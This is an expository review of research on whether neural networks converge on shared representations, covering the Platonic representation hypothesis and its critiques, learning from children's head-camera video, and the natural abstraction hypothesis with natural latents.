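Similarity scores can rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two causes. Wider representations have a higher chance level on measures such as CKA, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions divided by the number of inputs. Deeper models also offer more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers often report only the best-matching pair. Their correction works as follows:

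1. Compute the similarity of every pair of layers and take the highest score $s$.
2. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer match their images, and take the highest score again.
3. Repeat the shuffling many times and find the threshold $c$ that only a small share of the scores exceed.
4. Report $(s - c)/(1 - c)$, or 0 if $s$ is below $c$.

For example, a raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.125. After this correction, the growth of CKA and other global measures with model size largely disappeared, but mutual kNN, which measures how many nearest neighbours two models share, still showed significant agreement between vision and language models. Agreement on the distances to those neighbours did not persist. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are near each other.

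Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question how much even that agreement shows. Among only 1,024 images, a car's nearest neighbours may be the few other vehicles. Among millions, the nearest neighbour in a vision model can be a car in the same pose, while in a language model it is a caption about the same make. Both are reasonable neighbours, but they reflect different factors.

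When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the set from 1,024 to 15 million items, the overlap between the ten nearest neighbours in one vision model and those in one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The lower score is still about 12,000 times the chance level, but the models share fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. The score was stable when they kept the number of neighbours at 1% of the set. Pairs of models from the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets. One such pair was DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, which learn from very different views. Fine-grained agreement can therefore persist, at least in part, when the view scheme changes.

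Koepke and colleagues also found a weaker trend between language-model strength and alignment with the vision model DINOv2. Across 55 language models, the earlier rise in alignment did not continue among recent ones when they ranked the models by tests of reasoning and knowledge, but it partly continued when they used two measures closer to next-word prediction. They kept the vision model fixed within each comparison, so the result does not rule out further gains in alignment if vision and language models improve together.

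On ImageNet photographs, alignment between vision and language models stopped rising once captions reached roughly 100 to 250 words, though captions ran up to 500. On CKA, their agreement then reached 83–92% of the agreement between vision models, but on a measure that ranks all pairwise distances it reached only 51–58%. If missing information were the only obstacle, longer captions should have closed more of this gap. The models seem to receive much of the same information but organise its finer details differently.

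### The replies of September and October 2026

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) challenges the conclusion that convergence is only local. It argues that mutual kNN and CKA differ both in scale and in what they compare, since mutual kNN compares the identity of nearby inputs and CKA compares numerical similarities across the whole dataset. To separate scale from geometry, the paper uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects every input, and counts the links that two models share. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this overlap generally rose with model size after calibration, much as mutual kNN did.

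Agreement weakened once You et al. also compared distances. They gave each neighbour or link shared by two models less credit the more its distance differed between the models. At the second most lenient of their five settings, a 10% difference in distance reduced the credit to about 39%. The average local score fell to 39% of its original value at this setting, and the score for the trees to 35%. At the next stricter setting, the two scores fell to 5.8% and 5.5%. As the settings became stricter, the scores also grew less with model size. You et al. conclude that models converge at both scales on which inputs are related, but much less on how far apart those inputs are.

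Shi and colleagues replied to all these studies in October, arguing that much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. Each spanning tree links every input to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of those shared by vision and language models. The tree therefore mostly repeats a local measure. The remaining links matched more often than chance, but no trend with model size was established.

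They also found that the correction used by Gröger and colleagues can remove a real trend. The average chance level of CKA for two sets of $n$ inputs is

$$\frac{\sqrt{r_A r_B}}{n-1},$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the effective numbers of dimensions that the two representations use. With 1,024 inputs and 200 effective dimensions in each model, chance alone gives about 0.20. If the layer with the most dimensions sets the threshold, that threshold can grow faster than the score of the best-matching layers. The table shows the correlation between language-model size and CKA with vision models, before and after the correction.

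| Language-model family | Raw | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four families, so they regard global convergence as an open question. The evidence for it is also fragile, because LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three model sizes each, and scaling the features differently reversed the trend for BLOOMZ at the middle layers.

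They argue that in the larger evaluation sets of Koepke and colleagues, ten neighbours out of 15 million cover much shorter distances than ten out of 1,024, so the fall in overlap comes at least partly from a finer test. The models still disagree at that finer scale. Shi and colleagues measured how overlap changes with the number of images or texts. Their slopes imply that a tenfold increase multiplies overlap by about 0.27 for vision models paired with language models, 0.62 for pairs of vision models and 0.98 for Pythia models that differ only in their random seeds. Models with different recipes therefore lose some of their agreement on fine detail, while reruns of one recipe keep nearly all of it. The vision models differed in more than their views, so these figures cannot show how much of the loss is due to view schemes.

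### What agreement reveals about the world

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) offers a possible explanation for partial agreement. It models a representation as a sum of directions, one for each attribute of the input, plus noise. An object's attributes are the same for every model, but the weight and direction of each attribute depend on the model. Two inputs that share many attributes are then close together in any good model, while the overall geometry can differ.

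In support of this account, Bangachev and colleagues extracted sparse features from trained models and found that the features often agreed more across modalities than the original representations did. Language models and text-embedding models also agreed more on common words than on rare ones, as expected if scarce data make representations noisier.

The important assumption for the question of views is that every model gives at least a minimum weight to every attribute an object has. A colour learner that has discarded hue violates this assumption. Like the mixed-pairs example, the account therefore explains why models agree when they keep the same attributes but weight them differently, but not why they would all keep those attributes.

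Even complete agreement between models would not show what they represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object to inferring from similar internal structure that models represent reality. They draw on a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If an internal state responds to dogs, and also to horses in poor light, the correlation alone does not settle whether it stands for dogs or for something broader. On their view, we would also have to know how the rest of the system uses that state. The four objects illustrate a simpler version of the problem, since two learners trained on pairs matched by colour would have a CKA of 1 but neither would distinguish shapes.

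## Choosing views that lead to human-like concepts

Two learners can agree completely and still group objects in ways no person would. One proposed remedy is to train on views that resemble human visual experience. People see an object repeatedly as their eyes move, as they turn it in their hands and as they walk around it, and they sometimes hear its name while looking. If views decide which factors a learner keeps, training on these views should lead it to keep the same ones people do.

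We can read off what such experiences hold fixed in the same way as for an augmentation pipeline.

| Source of the pair | What differs between the views | What usually stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Two glances at a scene | Position in the visual field, visible part | Objects, lighting, room |
| Two moments while turning a toy | Orientation, apparent size, parts that fingers cover | The toy, its colour, the room |
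| Two moments while walking around a table | Viewpoint, background | The table, the lighting |
| A view and a word heard with it, such as "cup" | Everything the word leaves out | The kind of object |

Eye movements, handling and walking pair different views of one object, so they should help a learner recognise a particular cup from any side. They do not pair two different cups, whereas a shared word can. They also rarely change the lighting within a pair, so an object's hue remains part of the content that both views share, although the concept of a cup does not depend on hue.

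### How to measure human-likeness

In an odd-one-out task, people see three images and choose the one that fits least well with the others. To get a model's choice, researchers find the two images it represents most similarly and take the remaining one. The score is the share of trials on which the model and people choose the same image, and random guessing would score one third. For a red cup, a blue cup and a red ball, the colour learner would choose the ball, as most people probably would. The crop learner represents both shape and hue, so its choice would depend on which is more prominent.

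Researchers can also compare the errors that people and models make. If a person and a model each recognise 80% of images and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on about 68% of images. If they instead match on 84%, their agreement is halfway between chance and perfect. This comparison can distinguish between models with the same accuracy.

A third measure uses brain responses. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 brain-imaging studies of language models, 22 of which used an encoding model. These 22 studies give people and the language model the same inputs, fit a linear map from the model's representation to the brain activity, and score the map's predictions, usually by correlation. A representation with many dimensions gives the map more predictors. The review reports that comparing trained models with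 untrained ones of the same width can weaken or even reverse the apparent advantage of larger models.

Finally, researchers can test invariances with a version of STIR in which people replace the second model. They show people generated images that the model cannot distinguish from a particular photograph. If people cannot recognise the object in these images, the model discards information that people need to recognise it.

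A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. The colour learner may separate cups from balls as people do, but it gives a cup and a recoloured copy the same representation, even though people can easily see the difference. Most of the head-camera studies below measure only how well a simple classifier recognises objects from the representation. High accuracy on this test doesn't show that a model groups objects or makes mistakes as people do.

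### Pairs from time, gaze and handling

Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020), in *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, used SAYCam, a collection of about 500 hours of video from three children. The children wore head cameras for one or two hours a week between the ages of about 6 and 32 months. The method, temporal classification, works as follows:

1. Take the video from one child and cut it into episodes of 288 seconds. The 221 hours from the child known as S give about 2,800 episodes.
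2. Train a network to identify which episode a frame came from.
3. Freeze the network and train a linear classifier to recognise objects from its representation.

Frames from the same episode share a label, so they act much like positive pairs. Training therefore favors features that last for several minutes and distinguish one episode from another. Longer episodes improved recognition of objects in the child's video, and the best length was about five minutes.

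On ImageNet, a linear classifier reached 20.9% accuracy with the network trained by temporal classification on child S's episodes, compared with 16.4% for MoCo trained on edited copies of the same child's frames and 1.2% for an untrained network. In tests on the child's own surroundings and on videos of toys, temporal classification also did better than a version of MoCo that paired neighbouring frames. But the two methods differ in loss, edits and time span, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the view scheme. The test of episode lengths comes closer to isolating it, although longer episodes also mean fewer classes. The best network still used colour distortion and greyscale conversion, which Orhan and colleagues call unrealistic, though these edits improved accuracy only slightly.

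Eye tracking gives a closer approximation of what a child looks at. In *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning*, Yu, Aubret and colleagues (2024) used existing head-camera and eye-tracking recordings of 38 pairs of toddlers and caregivers playing with 24 toys. They cropped the video around where the wearer was looking, then trained SimCLR and BYOL to produce similar representations for frames close together in time. For comparison, they also cropped the same video at the centre of the frame or at random places.

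The table shows how accurately a linear classifier recognised the toys after training on the toddlers' video. A width of 128 pixels corresponds to about 14 degrees of the visual field.

| Crop width (pixels) | At the gaze point (%) | At the centre (%) | At random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 83.1 | 82.2 | 70.1 |
| 128 | 86.3 | 83.8 | 73.6 |
| 240 | 82.8 | 81.5 | 69.4 |
| 480 | 80.5 | 78.4 | 58.9 |

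Crops at the gaze point gave the highest accuracy at every size, but their lead over central crops was never more than 2.5 points. One likely reason for the small lead is that children tend to turn their heads towards what they look at. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) cites eye-tracking studies in which 80% of infants' and children's gaze fell within 20 degrees of the centre of the head-camera image. Crop size mattered more than centring the crop on the gaze point. Yu and colleagues suggest that a 128-pixel crop often contains a whole toy and little of the background.

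Moving or resizing the crop changes not only how views are paired but also what the images contain, since a random crop may contain no toy. The classifier's training and test images also showed toys that people were looking at, which probably favours an encoder trained on gaze-centred crops.

Another experiment changed only the maximum time between paired frames, from a thirtieth of a second to three seconds. With the toddlers' video, accuracy was highest at 1.5 seconds. With the adults' video, longer gaps only reduced accuracy. Toddlers looked longer at toys they were holding, so a longer gap was more likely to pair different sides of the same toy. For adults, it was probably more likely to pair different objects. The best way to choose views therefore depends partly on how the person wearing the camera behaves.

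These results support the prediction that handling helps a learner recognise one object from many viewpoints. They don't test whether handling leads the learner to form categories, because the classifier had to recognise the same 24 toys.

*Time to augment self-supervised visual representation learning* (2022) tested category recognition after training on pairs of views from natural interactions with objects, including object rotations and the observer's own movement. These pairs did not work very well alone, presumably because colours did not change within a pair. Combining them with standard augmentations raised category accuracy by 3.7 to 26.6 percentage points over the augmentations alone, across four test environments and three self-supervised methods. Natural pairs thus seem to add invariance to viewpoint, while colour augmentations add the invariance to colour that short interactions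 do not provide.

### Words heard while looking

Words can link different objects of the same kind. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a contrastive model on 61 hours of video from one child in the SAYCam dataset. The data contained 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. The model learned to match frames with utterances from the same moment and to separate frames and utterances from different moments.

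In each test, the model received a word and had to choose the matching image from four, much as in experiments with children. The main test used 22 concepts and frames from the child's own recordings. A second test used 64 concepts and pictures of single objects on white backgrounds.

| Model | Child's own surroundings (%) | Objects on white backgrounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the child's recordings | 61.6 | 34.7 |
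| Same data, with utterances shuffled | 26.7 | 25.6 |
| Same data, with a random, frozen vision encoder | 38.0 | 23.4 |
| CLIP | 66.7 | 99.4 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 |

Shuffling keeps every frame and utterance and changes only which ones are paired, so it isolates the effect of the view scheme. The result shows that the model learned from the child's pairs, but it doesn't show that these pairs are better than other informative ones. The lower scores on white backgrounds suggest that much of what the model learned depended on familiar objects and surroundings.

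One of the model's mistakes shows how pairing shapes a concept. In the recordings, people mostly said "hand" while the child was playing with sand, so the model associated the word with sand.

In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether this kind of learning works across families and on new images. They trained a contrastive model and a caption-generating model with the same recipe on four collections of similar size, including BabyView, a larger set of children's head-camera videos. They also measured how well the words matched the images in each collection by comparing CLIP's similarity scores for true and shuffled pairs. The test had two choices, so guessing would score 50%.

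| Training data | Match between images and words (0 to 1) | Contrastive model (%) | Caption-generating model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyView | 0.012 | 53.6 | 50.5 |
| Ego4D, from adults' head cameras | 0.017 | 50.8 | 49.3 |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 56.1 | 51.5 |
| Captioned photographs | 0.916 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| Captioned photographs, 75% of captions shuffled | not listed | 61.2 | 50.9 |
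| Captioned photographs, all captions shuffled | not listed | 48.8 | 49.4 |

The shuffled collections isolate the effect of pairing because they keep the same images and captions. The four original collections also differ in their images and vocabulary, so differences in their results could have several causes. Even with three quarters of the captions shuffled, the contrastive model did better than the one trained on instructional videos. Clear photographs and descriptive captions may therefore help in addition to accurate pairing.

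Lin and colleagues also used DevBench, an earlier test that compares models' responses with people's. Models that did better on the new test also tended to respond more like people on DevBench. Models trained on captioned photographs responded more like people on it than models trained on recordings of what children see and hear, which is evidence against a simple version of the proposal.

Word pairs also had little effect on the contrastive model's vision encoder. Its object-recognition score stayed between 66.2 and 66.6 whether a quarter or all of the captions were shuffled. The encoder also kept learning from images alone during this training, which may have preserved its existing representation.

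However, pairing each utterance with the camera image from the same moment is only a rough model of a child's experience. Lin and colleagues note that people often talk about what has just happened or is about to happen, and that gaze and pointing help show what a word refers to. A child may connect "cup" with a cup that a parent points at, even if the camera shows several other objects. A more realistic choice of views would have to include these cues.

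### The effect of what the recordings contain

Training on different images with the same view scheme shows how much data content matters. In *The BabyView dataset*, Long, Sparks and colleagues (2024) did this by training DINOv2 with its standard settings on several collections. BabyView contains 868 hours of video from 31 families, recorded when the children were between six months and about three years old.

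| Training images | ImageNet accuracy, linear classifier (%) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | 77.6 |
| Ego4D | 54.4 |
| SAYCam | 52.5 |
| BabyView, first 430 hours | 52.2 |
| SAYCam and all of BabyView | 53.3 |

With the same edits and training method, the choice of images made a difference of about 25 percentage points. The adult videos did almost as badly as the children's, so the problem is not specific to children's recordings. Extrapolating from smaller amounts of data, Long and colleagues estimated that DINOv2 would need more than 10 million hours of such video (over 1,100 years of continuous recording) to match people on ImageNet.

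This comparison provides little evidence about natural view schemes, because DINOv2 learned from edited copies of separate frames instead of pairing frames by time or gaze. The ImageNet-trained model also had an advantage because the test used the kind of image it had learned from. Long and colleagues point out that toddlers cannot classify all the ImageNet categories either, so the test does not directly measure child-like vision.

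Video from a few homes also gives a learner less chance to separate objects from their backgrounds. A learner that sees cups in only one kitchen can use the kitchen to recognise them. Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, found that models trained on a child's video were less focused on objects and more sensitive to backgrounds than a model trained on ImageNet. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) reports very poor generalisation from SAYCam to Ego4D and attributes it partly to SAYCam being less varied. Three babies in four homes recorded SAYCam, while 923 people at 74 sites recorded Ego4D.

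The content of the images may also explain part of the toddlers' advantage over adults in the toy experiment. Tsutsui and Crandall (2021), in *Reverse-engineer the Distributional Structure of Infant Egocentric Views*, found that children's views of toys were more diverse than adults'. Imitating the distribution of children's views improved image classifiers, even on pictures taken by an outside observer. Toddlers' and adults' images therefore differ in variety as well as in how long each object appears.

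### Architecture, labels and direct training

The training method can matter as much as the images. When Long and colleagues trained models on 430 hours of BabyView, MoCo v3 reached 27.3% accuracy on ImageNet and DINOv2 reached 52.2%. The two methods differ in their losses, view schemes and transformer patch sizes, so the gap can't be attributed to any one difference. Architecture and training details had much smaller effects in Vong and colleagues' experiments, where the alternative versions scored between 58.3% and 59.3% and the main model scored 61.6%. None of these scores measures human-likeness, so the ranking could differ on odd-one-out choices or brain responses.

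Labels give a learner direct information about human categories. The label "cup" groups pictures of different cups, which pairs of views made by handling one cup do not. Vong and colleagues estimated that one labelled example was worth at least seven examples from natural speech. A linear classifier trained on their vision encoder's outputs reached 65.9% accuracy with 1% of the labels and 81.6% with all of them. A model trained with labels might therefore form human-like categories even if its views are nothing like human experience.

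Designers could go further and adjust a representation until its odd-one-out choices match people's, or train it to predict brain activity. Success would show that human data can produce human-like responses, but not that natural views are necessary. Direct training may also have limited effects. López-Cardona and colleagues describe work by Meek and colleagues, who trained language models on either moral-reasoning examples or brain recordings made during moral judgements. Neither approach consistently improved the models' match to brain activity or their performance on the task.

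A direct test of the proposal would train two copies of the same network on the same head-camera frames, one with edited copies as views and the other with natural pairs. Researchers could use the gaze recordings from Yu and colleagues to choose natural pairs that follow what a child looks at and handles. They could then compare both models with people on odd-one-out choices, errors and invariances. Neither model should receive labels or speech in the first comparison, so that the effect of views can be separated from that of words.

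## Whether natural abstractions survive the dependence on views

If views determine concepts, minds with very different experiences should form different concepts. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which John Wentworth proposed, predicts much more agreement. It combines three claims:

1. The world has compact summaries. The information about a system that matters far away from it has far fewer dimensions than the system itself.
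2. A wide variety of minds learn roughly the same summaries.
3. The concepts that people use are among them.

For example, a gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but the rest of the machine responds almost entirely to its angle and speed. The first claim could be true without the others. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay critical of the hypothesis, compares this to general relativity, which may be the correct account of gravity even if many intelligent agents never believe it.

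### Natural latents and translation between agents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give the idea a mathematical form. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two observable parts of the world, such as two well-separated regions of a gas. A variable $\Lambda$ is a natural latent over these parts if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $\Lambda$.
- **Redundancy:** each part alone determines $\Lambda$, so $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$.

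In a gas at equilibrium, temperature approximately meets both conditions. We can estimate it precisely from either region, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing about the detailed motions in one region from those in the other.

The main theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who explain the same observations with different latent variables. It assumes that:

- they divide the observations into the same two parts;
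- they assign the same probabilities to everything that could happen in those parts;
- each agent's latent makes the two parts independent.

Whatever latent Bob uses, Alice can then be sure that hers is a function of his if and only if hers is natural. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other.

The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. Given Bob's latent, the two parts are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are too. But both always equal Alice's latent, and independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. Bob's latent therefore determines Alice's. For the converse, Bob could use $X_1$ as his latent, since the parts are independent given $X_1$. Alice's latent is then a function of his only if $X_1$ determines it. The same argument applies to $X_2$, so her latent must be redundant.

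The theorem also tolerates small errors. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000, and all biases are equally likely at the start. Knowing the second batch leaves only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether heads or tails had the majority in the first. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

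Natural latents do not always exist. An exact one requires the parts to be independent given some quantity that each part determines. Wentworth and Lorell also considered latents with some randomness of their own, which give weaker guarantees of translation. In the online version of *Natural Latents*, they first announced a proof that an approximate latent of this kind implies a deterministic one, then reported that the proof had a fatal flaw, so the question is still open.

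A translation that exists may also be impossible to carry out in practice. Chan, Lang and Jenner raised this problem in a 2023 critique of the earlier theory. An encrypted message can contain the same information as the original, but nobody can feasibly recover the original without the key. Wentworth agreed that the theory needed an account of how minds encode abstractions. The block-identifiability theorem has the same limitation, because its invertible function $h$ could be very hard to invert.

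### When content is a natural latent

We can apply Wentworth and Lorell's conditions to augmentation, which they do not discuss, by treating the two views in a positive pair as the two parts. Content then meets the redundancy condition, because it is the same in both views and an invertible renderer makes it recoverable from either one. The mediation condition is harder to meet, because it requires the views to be independent given the content. This holds only if the second view's style is drawn independently of the first's, given the content.

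*Natural Latents: The Concepts* describes a case where this holds. Alice draws random green and purple lines and sends Bob only the green ones, and Bob adds purple lines of his own. The green lines are the content and the purple lines are the style. Alice's purple lines don't help predict Bob's, so the green lines are a natural latent over the two pictures.

A small version of the running example shows how mediation can fail. Suppose each image shows a square or a circle in one of four hues, with all eight combinations equally common. The view scheme keeps the shape and sometimes replaces the hue with one drawn at random from the four. Shape is the content no matter how rarely the scheme redraws the hue.

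| Share of pairs in which hue is redrawn | Information about hue that the views still share (bits) | Uncertainty about the first hue, given the second view (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.92 | 0.08 |

In the first row, shape explains everything the views have in common and is a natural latent. In the second, the hue stays the same with probability $0.9 + 0.1/4 = 0.925$, so the views share 1.50 bits that shape does not explain, which is more than the one bit in shape itself.

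No exact natural latent exists in the second and third rows. Any quantity that both views determine can depend only on shape, because the two views can have any pair of hues. Shape alone does not make the views independent. But shape together with the first view's hue comes close. It meets the mediation condition exactly, and the second view determines it to within 0.50 bits in the second row and 0.08 bits in the third.

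The two formalisms therefore treat rare changes differently. Hue is style in every row, but in the last row it is almost part of a natural latent. The approximate version of natural latents seems to describe trained encoders better, since these encoders often keep factors that are highly stable across views.

Most augmentation pipelines do not sample a new style for each view. Mild colour jitter, for example, keeps the hues of both views close to that of the original photograph, so they remain correlated. Re-rendering a scene with a completely new hue would meet the mediation condition, and so would pairing two different animals of the same species. In the second case, fur colour may depend on species, as long as one animal's colour does not help predict the other's once we know the species.

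### How the choice of parts resembles the choice of views

*Natural Latents: The Concepts* also suggests that the general properties of dogs are a natural latent between individual dogs. If the parts are instead two photographs of the same dog, they also share its particular markings, so the choice of parts changes the latent.

Chan, Lang and Jenner made this dependence one of their main objections. Their example has two particles that are always both to the left or both to the right of a point, but whose positions are otherwise independent. If the two positions are the parts, the side is a natural latent, because each position reveals it and nothing else links them. But physicists may also describe the pair by its centre of mass and the displacement between the particles, which together contain the same information. If the two sides mirror each other, the displacement reveals nothing about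 the side, so the side is no longer redundant.

In the extreme case where the second part is an exact copy of the first, the entire first part meets both conditions for a natural latent. Similarly, every factor is content if the views never change anything. The theorem on translation therefore does not show that natural latents are compact. Chan, Lang and Jenner made a similar point about the earlier theorems, arguing that they did not show that summaries relevant at a distance are low-dimensional. Wentworth conceded that he had claimed too much.

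Their critique is about variables in general, but it seems to extend to view schemes. In the four-object example, if partners always match in colour and are otherwise random, colour is a natural latent over the pair. If the same objects are instead paired so that partners always match in shape, the natural latent is shape.

The translation theorem applies only to learners that assign the same probabilities to the observations. The colour learner and the crop learner do not, because their pairs have different distributions. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect them to share more than their content sets predict.

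The first claim of the hypothesis is the least affected, because once the parts are fixed, whether a compact natural latent exists is a fact about the world's statistics. Supporting the second claim requires a reason to expect different minds to divide the world into similar parts.

### Physical locality

Wentworth replied to Chan, Lang and Jenner that the local and causal structure of the universe strongly favours some ways of dividing it into parts. Physical influences pass between neighbouring places, and an agent's senses do not normally mix signals from distant places. We would therefore have little reason to treat five widely separated regions of space as one part.

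Locality also makes many differences in description harmless. If Alice records one region of a gas in different units from Bob, or uses any other invertible description of that region, she keeps the same information about it, so both conditions still hold for the same latent. Only descriptions that mix information across parts can change the result.

One of the critics remained tentatively sceptical, because a centre of mass and the distances from it are a reasonable way to describe a large group of particles. Many small local changes of description can also add up to a change that involves distant variables.

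Locality may rule out such mixtures, but it does not determine how large the parts are. Wentworth and Lorell consider 1,000 rolls of a die of unknown bias. Two batches of 500 rolls give nearly the same estimate of the bias, so the bias is approximately a natural latent over the batches. A single roll gives very little information about the bias, so the bias is a much worse approximation to a natural latent when each roll is a part.

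Locality also doesn't determine how far apart the parts should be. In the fixed-camera example, every time gap respects locality, but different gaps preserve different factors. Chan, Lang and Jenner raised a similar problem with the example of a gear, whose speed matters to someone nearby but not to anyone in another galaxy.

For images, locality supports some view schemes better than others. Two crops show different places in a scene, and two video frames show different moments. Colour distortion has no such interpretation, because a computer makes the second view by altering the first. Wentworth and Lorell's example of redundancy is the colour of a bicycle, which one can often recover from any small patch of it. This gives hue a claim to being natural, which the colour learner's training does not take into account. But SimCLR's poor results with crops alone suggest that learning from local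 parts can favour colour over the object categories people care about.

### Latents that survive many choices

A defender could also treat naturalness as a matter of degree, so that a latent that appears under many choices of parts is more natural than one that depends on a particular choice. Temperature would rank high, because one can divide a gas into regions in many ways and still find it. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* gives average energy as a natural latent between a gas's states at different times, so a quantity closely related to temperature also appears when the parts are times instead of regions.

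The definitions give this reply some mathematical support. Suppose $\Lambda$ is an exact natural latent over many small parts, and we merge the parts into larger groups that do not overlap. Each group determines $\Lambda$ because every part in it does, and the groups are independent given $\Lambda$ because all the parts are. So $\Lambda$ is also an exact natural latent over the groups. However, a latent that is natural over the groups may not be natural over the parts, as the single rolls of the die show.

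In the running example, shape ranks highest by this standard. All four view schemes in the experiment proposed earlier keep shape fixed, two keep position fixed, and one keeps hue fixed, so position would count as more natural than hue. If we added three schemes that change only position, hue would survive four of the seven and position only two. Shape would still come first, but the order of the other two depends on which schemes we include.

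Shape can be lost too, since a scheme that stretches objects would remove elongation. *Abstractions are not Natural* generalizes this challenge by offering to construct, for any proposed abstraction, a system that would lack it. The standard therefore needs a way to decide how much weight to give each choice of parts. An obvious option is to favor the choices that real agents encounter.

### Agents in one world

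The world constrains which pairs of views its agents receive. Objects persist, lighting usually changes slowly, and anything that moves sees its surroundings from several sides. Wentworth and Lorell add two reasons to expect such agents to use natural latents. A natural latent contains the least information needed to explain how the parts are related, which suits an agent with limited capacity for prediction. It also contains the most information available from each part alone, which suits an agent that cannot rely on any single input. They offer both reasons as intuitive expectations, not theorems about learning.

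The reply is stronger for agents that model the whole world than for contrastive learners. Such an agent would know how all its observations relate, so it could work out the natural latent for any choice of parts. The choice would then affect only which of its available concepts it uses at a given moment. A contrastive learner, however, may be unable to recover a factor that its views removed, even if a new task requires that factor.

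*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that agents need similar senses, constraints and goals, as well as a common environment, to form the same abstractions. If two otherwise identical systems explore the same world, one with a colour camera and the other with a black-and-white camera, only the first is likely to form a concept of blue. The black-and-white camera resembles an augmentation pipeline that turns every view grey.

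In another thought experiment in the essay, two systems differ only in their goals. They play a game on a grid of 36 black and white squares, and each has to use a short program. One scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and the other for making the outer rim white and the middle black. The first would probably divide the grid into top and bottom, and the second into rim and middle.

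A commenter replying below the essay accepts that the environments must be mostly the same but denies that the senses or goals must be. Humans cannot see infrared light or radio waves, but they developed concepts of both as their abilities grew. The commenter adds that each environment has a discrete set of natural abstractions. Narrow or weak agents use different subsets of it, while highly capable general agents can use nearly all of it. If such agents failed to converge under different goals, that would count against the hypothesis.

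On this reading, the colour learner and the crop learner are not a counterexample, because each could have learned part of a larger common set. The reply still predicts that learners will not use arbitrary mixtures of the abstractions in that set, but a designer can violate this prediction by choosing pairs of views that lead a learner to represent a mixture such as the sum of shape and hue. A defender could answer that no agent acting in the world would receive such pairs, but a designer can still supply them.

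Evidence from more ordinary experience supports only partial agreement. In Yu and colleagues' toy experiment, the same time gap probably produced different kinds of pairs for toddlers and adults, because they handled the toys differently. Agreement between today's large models is also hard to interpret. Many learn from photographs and text that people chose to produce, so the models' shared concepts could come from the world, from those choices, or from both.

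### Augmentations that copy real variation

If designers imitate the world when they choose views, the world may still influence which factors learners share. Crops resemble changes of gaze and partial obstruction, brightness changes resemble changes of light, and mirror flips resemble objects that face the other way. A designer who tries many augmentations and keeps the useful ones may be discovering which factors vary without changing what an object is. The world would then help determine the views, and separate designers could arrive at similar ones for the same reason.

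This reply fits some edits better than others. A large hue shift turns a red cup green while leaving the relations between hues intact, which ordinary lighting does not do. Some real changes, such as snow melting in satellite images, have no artificial counterpart. An edit that imitates irrelevant variation in one field can also destroy useful information in another, as greyscale conversion did in Burgert and colleagues' satellite tasks.

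The way designers choose augmentations also weakens the reply as evidence for the third claim. Chen and colleagues compared augmentations by accuracy on ImageNet, whose categories people defined. If this procedure produces encoders with human-like concepts, that is partly because human labels guided the choice of augmentations, even though the encoders never trained on those labels.

One could separate the world's influence on the learned concepts from the designers' by photographing the same objects repeatedly in ordinary use and measuring how much each factor varies between photographs. Designers would then match their augmentations to that variation without looking at recognition scores. If the resulting learners agreed with one another and with people more than learners trained on equally strong but unrealistic augmentations did, that would be evidence that the concepts came from the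 world through the views.
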